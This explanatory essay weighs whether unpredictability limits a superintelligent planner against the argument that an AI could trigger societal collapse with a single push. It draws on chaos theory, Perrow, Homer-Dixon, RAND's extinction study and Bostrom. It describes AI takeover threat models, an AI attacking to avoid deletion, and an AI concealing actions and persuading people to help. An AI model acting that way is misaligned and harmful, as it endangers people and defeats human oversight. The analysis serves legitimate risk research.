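# Triggering a collapse compared with engineering a specific outcome

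## Why unpredictability is thought to limit a planner

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much a very intelligent system could achieve by planning. Some imagine a superintelligence, an AI system far better at reasoning than any person, planning a long series of moves that leads society to an outcome it has chosen. Sceptics answer that such plans would fail. They argue that weather, markets and politics amplify small differences, so forecasts made years ahead will be wrong, and extra intelligence will help only a little. This is the ceiling argument, the claim that unpredictability limits what any planner, however intelligent, can achieve over long horizons.

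A common reply, called the trigger argument, is that causing a collapse takes a large enough push but no forecast of what follows. An attacker who wants to ruin a society may therefore need much less foresight than someone who wants a particular government or economy to emerge. The dispute draws on dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how things change over time under fixed rules.

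### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting condition grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to quite different results. This can happen even when the system's rules are deterministic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw this in the early 1960s, when he restarted a simplified weather simulation from rounded figures and got a different forecast.

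The growth of errors sets a limit on how far ahead anyone can see. Let δ be the error in the first measurement, Δ the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, and λ the rate at which errors grow (the Lyapunov exponent). After a time t the error has grown to δ multiplied by e^(λt). It reaches Δ at the time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

and this T is the prediction horizon. Because of the logarithm, better measurement pays badly. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement in the first measurement buys about ten more days, since a thousand is roughly two multiplied by itself ten times. The next thousandfold improvement buys another ten. To see a hundred days further, the forecaster would have to measure about 10^30 times more precisely.

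Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, calculated how an aiming error grows on an idealised pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm, and the ball bounces off them without friction or loss of speed. Suppose the ball hits a disk a small distance d to one side of where the player aimed. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a slightly different slope, and its direction after the bounce changes by at least 2d/R. By the time it reaches the next disk, it is off course by at least 2Ld/R, which is five times the original error.

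Twelve bounces multiply the error by about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom then grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, and nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger treated the width of an atom as the smallest physically possible aiming error. The exact limit hardly affects his result, because a launcher a million times more precise would add fewer than nine predictable bounces.

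In the atmosphere, the returns from better measurements may be even smaller. The formula assumes a single rate of growth, but small eddies change faster than large weather systems, and errors in them double faster too. Each refinement of the measurements then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added five days, and each later one added half as much as the one before it, the total would never pass ten days. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that there seems to be a fixed time horizon for such flows, however small the initial uncertainty. In the simulations that Selz and Craig discuss in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny disturbances grow quickly where warm air rises and vapour condenses, then spread until they affect the largest planetary patterns after about two weeks, which suggests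 a similar limit.

A planner may also misjudge how far ahead it can predict. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that an algorithmic agent cannot, in general, compute this limit. A result of this kind rules out a single method that works for every system, but weather forecasters estimate their own limit well enough by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### Computational irreducibility

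Chaos makes forecasts fail because measurements are imperfect. Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would face another obstacle, which is that some processes appear to have no shortcut. A bank can calculate the balance of a savings account a hundred years from now with one formula, without adding up the interest year by year. For a process with no such shortcut, the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to carry out all of them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this property computational irreducibility.

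One of his examples is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In the version he numbered Rule 30, the pattern is so irregular that nobody has found a quick formula for the colour of the middle cell at a given step. Nobody has proved that such a formula is impossible either, so Rule 30 is suspected, but not known, to be irreducible.

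A chaotic process can still have a shortcut for calculating its later states. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step doubles it and drops the whole part. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step, yet multiplying the starting number by 2^1000 and dropping the whole part once gives the result of a thousand steps.

How much irreducibility hampers a planner depends on how fast the planner can simulate the process. A computer that runs through the steps faster than the world does will still produce a forecast, which is how weather centres work. A society is harder to simulate because a faithful model would have to include its people and their reactions to the forecast. Rough models may be good enough for averages and trends, since a process can have a shortcut for those even if it has none for its details.

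### The ceiling argument

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) frame the argument as a reply to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to weaker systems. Some uncertainty always remains, because instruments have finite precision and heat and quantum effects add noise. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows until the forecast is useless, which leaves a planner little basis for preferring one action to another. They conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

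AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of plan that unpredictability is thought to rule out. An AI confined to a box makes a remark to its user, which changes the user's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too intricate for any human to trace, that ends with microscopic factories capable of killing everyone. The plan fails because such a chain has to pass through something chaotic at some point. AI Impacts admits that few people base their worries on a story like this.

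A comparison of three games on the same page makes the idea of a ceiling more exact. Nearly everyone plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so more intelligence doesn't help. In chess, the best machines have been better than the best humans since 1997, so there was room above human skill. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back. The benefit of more intelligence in a real task therefore depends on whether the task is more like chess or pinball.

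Persuasion may be unpredictable in the way pinball is. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting them grow on a timescale of under a second. In whatever respects a brain is chaotic, even a physically perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second. That would prevent an AI from finding the ideal thing to say to somebody by testing sentences on a simulated copy. Heninger and Johnson consider it partly unsolved whether the brain as a whole is chaotic, and how much any such chaos affects ordinary behaviour. A manipulator may not need a simulation, though, since advertisers and fraudsters do well with rules of thumb.

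Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reach a similar conclusion while relying less on physics. They call large real-life systems "chaotic" without claiming that these systems meet the formal definition. They argue that a sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple one over a short horizon, but that this advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, until nobody does better than a few basic heuristics that need only modest ability. They expect AI to excel at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as software or bridge design, and to have much less of an advantage in setting strategy for a company or a country. In their view, the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans assisted by short-term AI systems.

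Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the cognitive scores of Swedish men at army entrance examinations. Doctors average 7.4 and economists 7.0, while parliamentarians average 6.4 and mayors 6.2, which they take as a sign that intelligence helps less with long-range decisions. The data support this only weakly. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees average 6.7, close to the 6.8 of lawyers and judges. Scores among chief executives also rise with firm size, even though larger firms involve more people and so, by the argument, should be less predictable. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may instead need charisma or other qualities that employers trade off against intelligence. It also doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

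None of these writers claims that intelligence becomes useless. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including hacking, and that a system able to carry out long-term plans is possible. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its course is not. For example, we can predict that next July will probably be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather on a given day. They add that the statistics of some systems are harder to predict. They may drift unpredictably, or the system may be multistable, meaning that it can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts.

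### How close people are to the ceiling

Even if there is a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, it significantly constrains a superintelligence only if it is near the human level. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that trained humans are already near that limit. It therefore predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, a prediction that experience can test.

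By 2026 AI forecasters had roughly caught up with human forecasters. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters still did better than the ten best bots, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

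Parity between AI and human forecasters could mean that both have reached the limit, or that AI is passing the human level as it improves. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent on sports results and film revenues, argues that the limit is near. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are a poor guide because leagues try to keep matches even. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professionals have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as one would expect from the sports figures. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

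These contests leave out much of what a planner needs. The cup covers four months, while the ceiling argument is about years. A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if it takes one action instead of another. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

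### Steering and breaking

Many critics deny that a planner must be able to predict a process to control it. Someone who cannot forecast a process can often avoid it or correct it as it unfolds. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, so they seldom need to know what it would do among the disks. Engineers use feedback control to hold unstable processes steady, measuring and adjusting them many times a second. AI Impacts concedes that people too might be controllable by signals that arrive faster than the chaos in their brains develops. Critics also object that the argument, taken strictly, would show that humans cannot plan either. To place the limit on planning just above human ability, its defenders would have to show that people have already found most of the regularity in the world, and nobody has shown this.

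A narrower reply is that even if long-range steering is impossible, the same limit may not apply to destruction. This reply relies on the idea of a stable state, a condition to which a system returns after small disturbances. A ship floating upright is in a stable state because the balance of weight and buoyancy brings it back after a wave tips it. A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of all conditions from which the system, left alone, ends in that state. The edge of the basin is a threshold, beyond which the system no longer returns. For the ship, the threshold is a certain angle of tilt, past which the hull rolls over and comes to rest upside down, which is also a stable state. A push is any deliberate disturbance, and the smallest push that can carry a system over a threshold is the minimal critical shock.

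Multistability (having more than one stable state), which Heninger and Johnson list among the obstacles to prediction, could help an attacker who only wants to drive a system out of its present state. The attacker might be able to calculate how far the system must be pushed without predicting what happens afterwards, just as a naval architect can calculate the angle at which a ship will capsize without forecasting the waves or knowing where the hull will drift.

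For a society, the equivalent of capsizing is a collapse, a large and lasting loss of functions on which people depend, such as food supply, electricity and public order. A blackout that engineers repair within a week does not count, and human extinction is a further and harder outcome. A specific outcome is a particular state that the attacker chose beforehand, such as a certain faction holding power ten years after the disturbance. A planner who cannot correct course along the way would have to forecast the whole ten years to achieve this, which is beyond the prediction horizon. An attacker who wanted only a collapse would need to predict events only up to the threshold, and perhaps not even that far if the push were large enough. If societies have such thresholds, an agent that cannot predict enough to bring about a specific outcome may still be able to cause a collapse.

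## The case that an attacker needs only a push

People who make the trigger argument can accept that nobody can forecast a society's distant future. A reader's comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay contains the core of it: chaos limits the goals at which anyone can aim an AI, but it does little to limit the much wider range of things a destructive AI might do. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

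1. Modern societies depend on tightly linked systems, such as power, transport, finance and communications, so a failure in one place can spread quickly to others.
2. These systems have thresholds that a push could carry them over.
3. Pushing a system over a threshold takes no knowledge of the path it will follow afterwards.
4. The attacker would be satisfied with many different kinds of ruin.
5. The attacker may be able to try repeatedly, and one success is enough.

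Premise 3 is the hardest to dispute because, as with the capsizing ship, the minimal critical shock does not depend on what happens beyond the threshold. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about real societies and need evidence.

Premise 5 relies on small chances adding up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. But defenders learn from failed attacks. If they halve the attacker's chance after every attempt, the successive chances are 2 percent, 1 percent, 0.5 percent and so on, and the attacker's overall chance of success stays below 4 percent however many attempts they make.

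An attacker also has to survive its failures to try again. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, suggest that an AI might attack even if it could try only once, because an AI that wants to preserve itself and expects people to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Society could then face many attempts, each by a different system. However, they are writing about AI takeover, which requires more than a collapse does because the AI must still be in control afterwards.

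### Counting the outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, proposed a measure that can put a number on premise 4. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts with everything that could happen and ranks it by how much the agent would like it. He then counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divides by the total number of outcomes. If the resulting fraction is p, the agent's optimisation power in bits is

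log₂(1/p)

Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough. Getting a fair coin to land heads takes one bit, and getting ten heads in a row takes ten.

Suppose a push could lead to a million equally likely aftermaths, 100,000 of which count as collapse. An attacker who wants any collapse succeeds with one in ten of these aftermaths, which corresponds to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits of selection. An attacker who wants one particular aftermath needs log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. A random push is therefore 100,000 times more likely to satisfy the first attacker, a difference of about 16.6 bits.

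This calculation treats all the aftermaths as equally likely, which ignores the forces that return a disturbed system to normal. After a disaster, engineers repair power lines, shops find new suppliers, and neighbouring regions send help. Another comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay explains why such responses work. Controllers that observe and correct a system often enough can cancel a disturbance even if they are much less intelligent than whoever caused it, unless the disturbance disables them too. Recovery may therefore be far more likely than a count of outcomes suggests.

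Yudkowsky's definition can account for this. Its simplest form counts outcomes, but he also allows them to be weighted by how likely each would be if nothing were optimising. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by adding a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action.

In the example, the default action could be a random push. Suppose that restoring forces are so strong that only one random push in a thousand ends in collapse, and that the 100,000 ruined aftermaths are still equally likely. Causing a collapse now takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, while causing one particular collapse takes log₂(100,000,000), or about 26.6 bits.

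Restoring forces make both goals harder, but the difference between them is still 16.6 bits. This difference alone is not enough to establish the trigger argument, because a collapse could be 100,000 times easier to cause than a chosen outcome and still be too hard for any attacker. Showing that an attacker could cause a collapse would require knowing how often real disturbances end in one, and the count of outcomes is not evidence of that.

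The count also depends on how an analyst divides up the outcomes, even if the society and the attacker stay the same. Suppose the analyst splits each of the 900,000 aftermaths without collapse into ten, perhaps by recording which city recovers first. Now 100,000 of 9.1 million aftermaths are collapses, and causing a collapse takes 6.5 bits instead of 3.3. An analyst who lists only "collapse" and "no collapse", and treats them as equally likely, gets one bit.

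The figure for the chosen outcome is just as flexible, because few planners care about every detail of the future. A planner who wants a certain faction to hold power may not mind what happens to the railways. If 10,000 of the million aftermaths would satisfy this planner, the goal takes only 6.6 bits, about twice as many as a collapse. Much of the difference in the original example therefore comes from assuming that a specific outcome means a single aftermath.

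Even with a good list of outcomes, bits don't measure how hard something is to do. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two tasks that each produce a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so the task takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, but a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the string must be a music file that sounds pleasant. Far more strings qualify, so this takes fewer bits, but most people would find it much harder.

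Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that someone guessing strings at random would find it harder than the second. His measure describes how hard a task is for someone guessing blindly. An attacker with some understanding of the world might find an unlikely outcome easy to cause, or a fairly common one hard. As another comment in the same discussion put it, "much depends on the lay of the surrounding land".

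### Accidents in tightly linked systems

Much of the thinking behind premise 1 is older than the debate about AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow began to develop it in a 1979 paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together, even when people run them carefully.

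Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning separate failures can combine in ways that its designers did not expect and its operators cannot understand in time. The second is tight coupling, meaning its parts affect one another so quickly and strongly that failures can spread before anyone can stop them.

The accident at Three Mile Island shows both properties. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, it probably began when a leak of about a cup of water produced a false control signal, which stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed the pumps' valves two days earlier. A relief valve then opened and failed to close. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed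 it had closed. All of this happened within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the reactor's coolant escaped.

Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would solve the problem, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. Complexity and tight coupling also require conflicting forms of organisation. Operators need the freedom to respond to surprises, but in a tightly coupled system each operator's actions quickly affect the others, which calls for central control. He preferred to divide a system into modules so that a failure in one cannot spread to the rest.

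His theory supports part of the trigger argument. A small cause can have a very large effect, and the people in charge may be unable to stop it because they can't predict what the system will do. This unpredictability hampers planners too. It also hampers attackers, since an outsider will usually struggle to find a combination of failures that the designers never imagined.

The theory gives much less support to the idea that a push could bring down a society. Perrow was writing about accidents in single plants, ships and aircraft, and he counted a technology as potentially catastrophic if it could kill hundreds of people at once or harm thousands or millions more. A country can suffer harm on that scale without collapsing. At Three Mile Island, the containment building withstood a hydrogen explosion that reached half its design pressure.

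Perrow also limited how far his explanation applied. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He writes that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima qualifies, because their managers had not tried hard enough. Complexity and coupling made those disasters worse but did not cause them. He describes the 2008 financial crisis similarly: tight coupling spread the losses, but firms had ignored years of warnings. The larger disasters he discusses therefore depended on long neglect as well as a final push.

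### Deliberate attacks on complex societies

In *The Rise of Complex Terrorism* (Foreign Policy, 2002), the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon applied similar ideas to deliberate attacks. Writing shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he treated a modern society as a set of networks of nodes, such as factories and cities, and the links between them. As societies grow richer, they add nodes and links and move goods and information along the links faster. They also concentrate valuable people and equipment in a few places to save money.

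Homer-Dixon compared a tightly coupled network to drivers following one another too closely on a motorway. If one driver brakes for a deer, many cars may crash. His real example was from August 1996, when a power line in Oregon failed, overloading other lines along the West Coast and cutting off electricity to 4 million people in nine states. Such networks are nonlinear, meaning that the damage need not be proportional to the disturbance.

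Homer-Dixon also came close to stating premise 4. He argued that complex terrorism works particularly well if the attackers want only widespread fear and economic disruption, because they then have more targets to choose from than they would with a specific political aim. This advantage differs slightly from the one in the bits calculation, where a vague goal helps the attacker because more of the possible results count as success. The two advantages often occur together, but an attacker could have many targets and still find that none of them leads to collapse.

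Homer-Dixon said that a random push would usually fail. Attackers must choose "the right nodes in the right networks", or the damage will stay local and the network will keep working. Much depends on redundancy, the degree to which undamaged parts can take over the work of damaged ones. Premise 3 therefore helps the attacker less than it first appears to, because an attacker who doesn't need to forecast the aftermath still has to understand the network as it is now.

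His best example of redundancy is the attacks of 11 September. They killed thousands of people and did at least $30 billion of direct damage, but did not cause catastrophic failures in American finance or communications. Many firms in the World Trade Center had backup sites elsewhere. The Nasdaq stock exchange lost its headquarters, but its data centres in other states stayed connected to traders, and its officials later claimed they could have restarted trading within hours.

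Homer-Dixon thought the greatest damage came from fear. Frightened people spend less and firms invest less, and he estimated that the worldwide cost in lost growth and lower share prices could exceed a trillion dollars. The attacks probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so the damage would be more than a million times the expense. This is good evidence that a small group can do enormous harm, but the economy kept functioning.

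He nevertheless claimed that there were dozens of fairly simple ways to bring modern societies "to their knees". His evidence does not support so strong a claim, because people recovered from the blackout, the financial shock and the other disruptions he cited. No terrorist group has brought down a rich country in the two decades since. This counts somewhat against his claim, though part of the reason may be that few groups had both the skill and the wish to try.

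Perrow, however, gave natural and industrial disasters priority over terrorism because they are much more likely, according to *Risky business* (2007), Lewis Branscomb's review of Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* in Issues in Science and Technology. Perrow thought that most measures against these disasters would also reduce the harm from attacks. He wanted governments to make targets smaller by dispersing people and industry, which would weaken premise 1 whoever the attacker was.

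### Disruption, collapse and extinction

The claim that an attacker needs only a push can mean three things:

- **The disruption claim:** a push can cause serious disruption.
- **The collapse claim:** a push can cause a lasting collapse.
- **The extinction claim:** a push can cause human extinction.

Perrow's accidents and the 1996 blackout are good evidence for the disruption claim. The collapse claim also requires that people go years without restoring what they lost, and neither example is evidence of that. The extinction claim is true only if the damage reaches every group of survivors, including those who depended least on the failed systems.

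Some invented numbers show how much the additional steps can matter. Suppose that one push in ten causes serious disruption, one serious disruption in a hundred becomes a collapse, and one collapse in a hundred ends in extinction. Then one push in 1,000 causes a collapse, and one in 100,000 causes extinction. More examples of blackouts would improve the estimate of the first number but would do little to improve the other two.

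Writers on AI often support the extinction claim without assuming that societies are fragile. For example, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems that coordinated against humanity could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His main reason is how many AI systems there might be. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. These copies could earn money, pay for more copies, recruit human allies and develop weapons.

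That is an argument from numbers and resources, and it does not require attack to be easier than defence. Karnofsky rejects the picture of society behind premise 2. He calls civilisation "pretty robust" and notes that it has come through world wars and other upheavals over the past century without seeming to come very close to collapse. The AI systems he describes build up strength over time and respond to what people do, which is a form of feedback control, whereas the attacker in the trigger argument gives one push and waits. People who accept his conclusion don't need the trigger argument, and rejecting his conclusion would tell them little about whether a push is enough.

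The physicist Michael Nielsen comes closer to saying that destruction is easy. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions for making something that would destroy the world. One of his illustrations is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. Something a little like this really happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes began to release oxygen and probably poisoned many other forms of life.

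A recipe for ruin would meet premise 3 perfectly, since anyone who used it could ignore how societies respond. But whether such recipes exist depends on physics and technology. Evidence about power grids and financial markets can't settle that question, because ice-nine would endanger a robust society as much as a fragile one. Nielsen does not claim to know that these recipes exist, but he finds them plausible. His intuition is that a superintelligence could discover them, though he accepts that it might fail.

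Nielsen also argues that making a safe AI system unsafe is far easier than building a safe one. He compares elaborate safety schemes to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes poisonous if the cook gets a single quantity wrong. This resembles the bits calculation, because very few versions of the soup are safe and nearly any change ruins it. But the soup is a poor model of a society, which survives errors and failures every day because people notice and correct many of them.

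In *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, discusses whether attack is easier than defence. It points out that a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. It also argues that a much more intelligent AI might invent technologies that nobody can foresee, which would put people at a disadvantage because they would have no idea how to defend against them.

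The difference in speed between viruses and vaccines gives an attacker an advantage, but that advantage comes from how diseases spread and may not carry over to other kinds of attack. The point about unknown technologies is weaker, because other AI systems might invent defences that are as hard to foresee as anything an advanced AI might invent for an attack. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it cannot show that the attacker would win.

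## The case that a push without a plan achieves little

Critics of the trigger argument can accept that societies have thresholds and that a large enough push would carry a society past one. They object that an attacker with no plan does nothing in the months and years after the push, while millions of people repair, ration and rebuild. If those people succeed, the attacker has caused only a disruption. To stop them, the attacker would have to keep watching and responding to what they did, which takes much of the foresight and control that the trigger argument treats as unnecessary.

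Critics add that the attacker cannot control the results of such a push and may like them even less than the present. The push may also hurt the attacker, especially an AI that relies on human industry. Even if the attacker escapes harm, a random collapse may serve none of its goals.

### The RAND study of extinction

How much an attacker would have to do after the push depends on how much destruction it wants. Extinction is the extreme case. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American think tank, asked whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed, not whether it would want to. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they were interested only in the death of the whole species, not in a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

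The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then looked for a single convincing scenario that would refute it. Failing to find one would not prove the hypothesis, because the team may have overlooked some methods.

The team studied nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, which would be cataclysmic but would leave some people alive. They could not rule out extinction through disease, but killing everyone would be hard. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis,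 because in principle it could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. But the researchers found it unclear how AI might help bring this about, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

From these scenarios, the team derived four things that an AI would need:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control of the key physical systems that create the threat
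- the ability to persuade people to help, and to conceal its actions for long enough
- the ability to continue without people

Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail. The need to continue without people is the most relevant to the trigger argument. He includes it because an attacker would still have to act after society started to collapse, to reach remote communities and people who had isolated themselves. By then, the workers who kept power stations and data centres running might be dead or in hiding. In the disease scenario, the researchers expected the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. A successful push could therefore disable the attacker before it had finished.

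*Extinction of the human species* adds that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it left any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and if people's efforts to understand and respond to the threat failed.

This is a good argument against the idea that a random push would lead to extinction, but a much weaker one about collapse. An attacker that wanted only a collapse would need to reach some physical systems and avoid detection until the push, but it wouldn't have to hunt for survivors or outlast the people who maintain it. A careless system might also cause a collapse without having a destructive objective.

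RAND ran a separate exercise about a crisis with no clear objective behind it. Participants advised the US president on a cyberattack, and about a week into the game they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and armed forces, and nobody knew why. The designers chose these events to see how people would respond, so the exercise isn't evidence that such agents will appear or that the damage would last.

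The extinction study also gives a reason to doubt that follow-up action is always necessary. The researchers, quoted in The Sociable, warned that a collapse would leave survivors more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The risk of extinction could then be high even if enough people survived to rebuild.

Whether this helps an attacker depends on how quickly the survivors recover. Suppose that catastrophes severe enough to finish off a weakened population occur once every 10,000 years on average, and that recovery takes 500 years on average. If both happen at constant rates, the chance that a fatal catastrophe comes before recovery is

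(1/10,000) / (1/10,000 + 1/500)

or about 5 percent. If recovery takes 5,000 years, the chance is about 33 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that an attacker who did nothing after the push would be counting on the survivors to stay weak for a very long time.

Vermeer has remained sceptical. Quoted in the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he calls predictions of extinction by AI "better understood as prophecies", because they all involve untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers a precise probability, but his own study also needed assumptions about what a future AI could do. The column's headline goes further than that study, which did not rule out extinction.

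### Taking control instead of killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to reduce threats to human survival, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complained that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that they had overlooked the most important danger, that AI might take control, though people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule.

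The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory counts 1,150 deaths from the bombing, or about one for every 7,800 inhabitants of the country. An AI that took control of humanity by killing a similar share of people could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. It might not need much force, because it could spread persuasive stories or pay people to do what it wanted.

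One reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had asked only whether certain methods could kill everyone. The Observatory answered that control makes killing easier, because a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, and that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. This answer is persuasive if the AI can keep control. Having to continue without people would also be less of an obstacle, because an AI that ruled a functioning society could keep them working until machines could replace them.

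Part of the disagreement is over what "doom" means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. RAND studied extinction, and the Observatory was mainly worried about loss of control.

The Observatory's reply doesn't support the trigger argument, though, because it relies on a controlled result. German forces were already fighting inside the Netherlands when they bombed Rotterdam and threatened to bomb other cities if the Dutch fought on. The Dutch commander then ordered his troops to stop fighting, and nearly all of them obeyed. German officials then ran the country largely through its existing civil service. This was possible because Dutch institutions still worked. If a random collapse had destroyed them, nobody could have surrendered on the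 country's behalf or carried out the occupiers' instructions.

The ratio of deaths to inhabitants also omits most of what it took to control the country, including the soldiers who died in the invasion and the troops and police who held the country against strikes and resistance for the next five years. An AI that took over in a similar way would have to keep observing people and responding to them. Feedback control might let it do this without long-range forecasts, which is a serious reply to the ceiling argument. But the AI would be steering society towards a specific outcome, its own rule, and a single push followed by chaos would be a poor way to achieve that.

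### Why hostile people have not caused a collapse

Another objection to the trigger argument is that if causing a collapse takes so little foresight, hostile people should be able to do it without superhuman intelligence, yet none of them has brought down modern civilisation. Defenders of the argument have to explain why nobody has caused a collapse if it is easy, or how greater intelligence would help if it is hard, given that they don't consider foresight the obstacle.

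They might say that few people want a collapse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He expects any large population to include a few people who would commit mass destruction, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. The danger depends on how many of them also have the means. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, and N people chosen at random acquire the means, the chance that at least one of them belongs to it is

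1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

If one person in a million wants to trigger a collapse, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is 0.1 percent for a thousand people, 63 percent for a million, and more than 99.99 percent for ten million. The rarity of such motives therefore protects a society only while few people have the means to act on them.

Some groups have had motives of roughly this kind. Bostrom mentions al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

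A shortage of hostile people also can't explain why accidents haven't caused a collapse. If a push needs no plan, an earthquake, a war or a grid failure should sometimes cause one, as an attack would. Defenders of that view can answer that accidents rarely strike the weakest part of a system, or several weak parts at once, but they then concede Homer-Dixon's point that an attacker must know where to push.

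A better explanation is that the means have been scarce. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, and illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common household materials. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are hard to produce, but nobody could have known that a bomb would require them before physicists did the research.

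Some governments have had the means to cause a collapse. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads, which Bostrom considers more than enough to devastate civilisation. The United States and the Soviet Union held most of them, but each expected that if it struck first, the other would retaliate with weapons that survived, such as those on submarines. Both therefore had strong reasons not to cause a collapse. Other groups might have wanted one, but they could not get the weapons.

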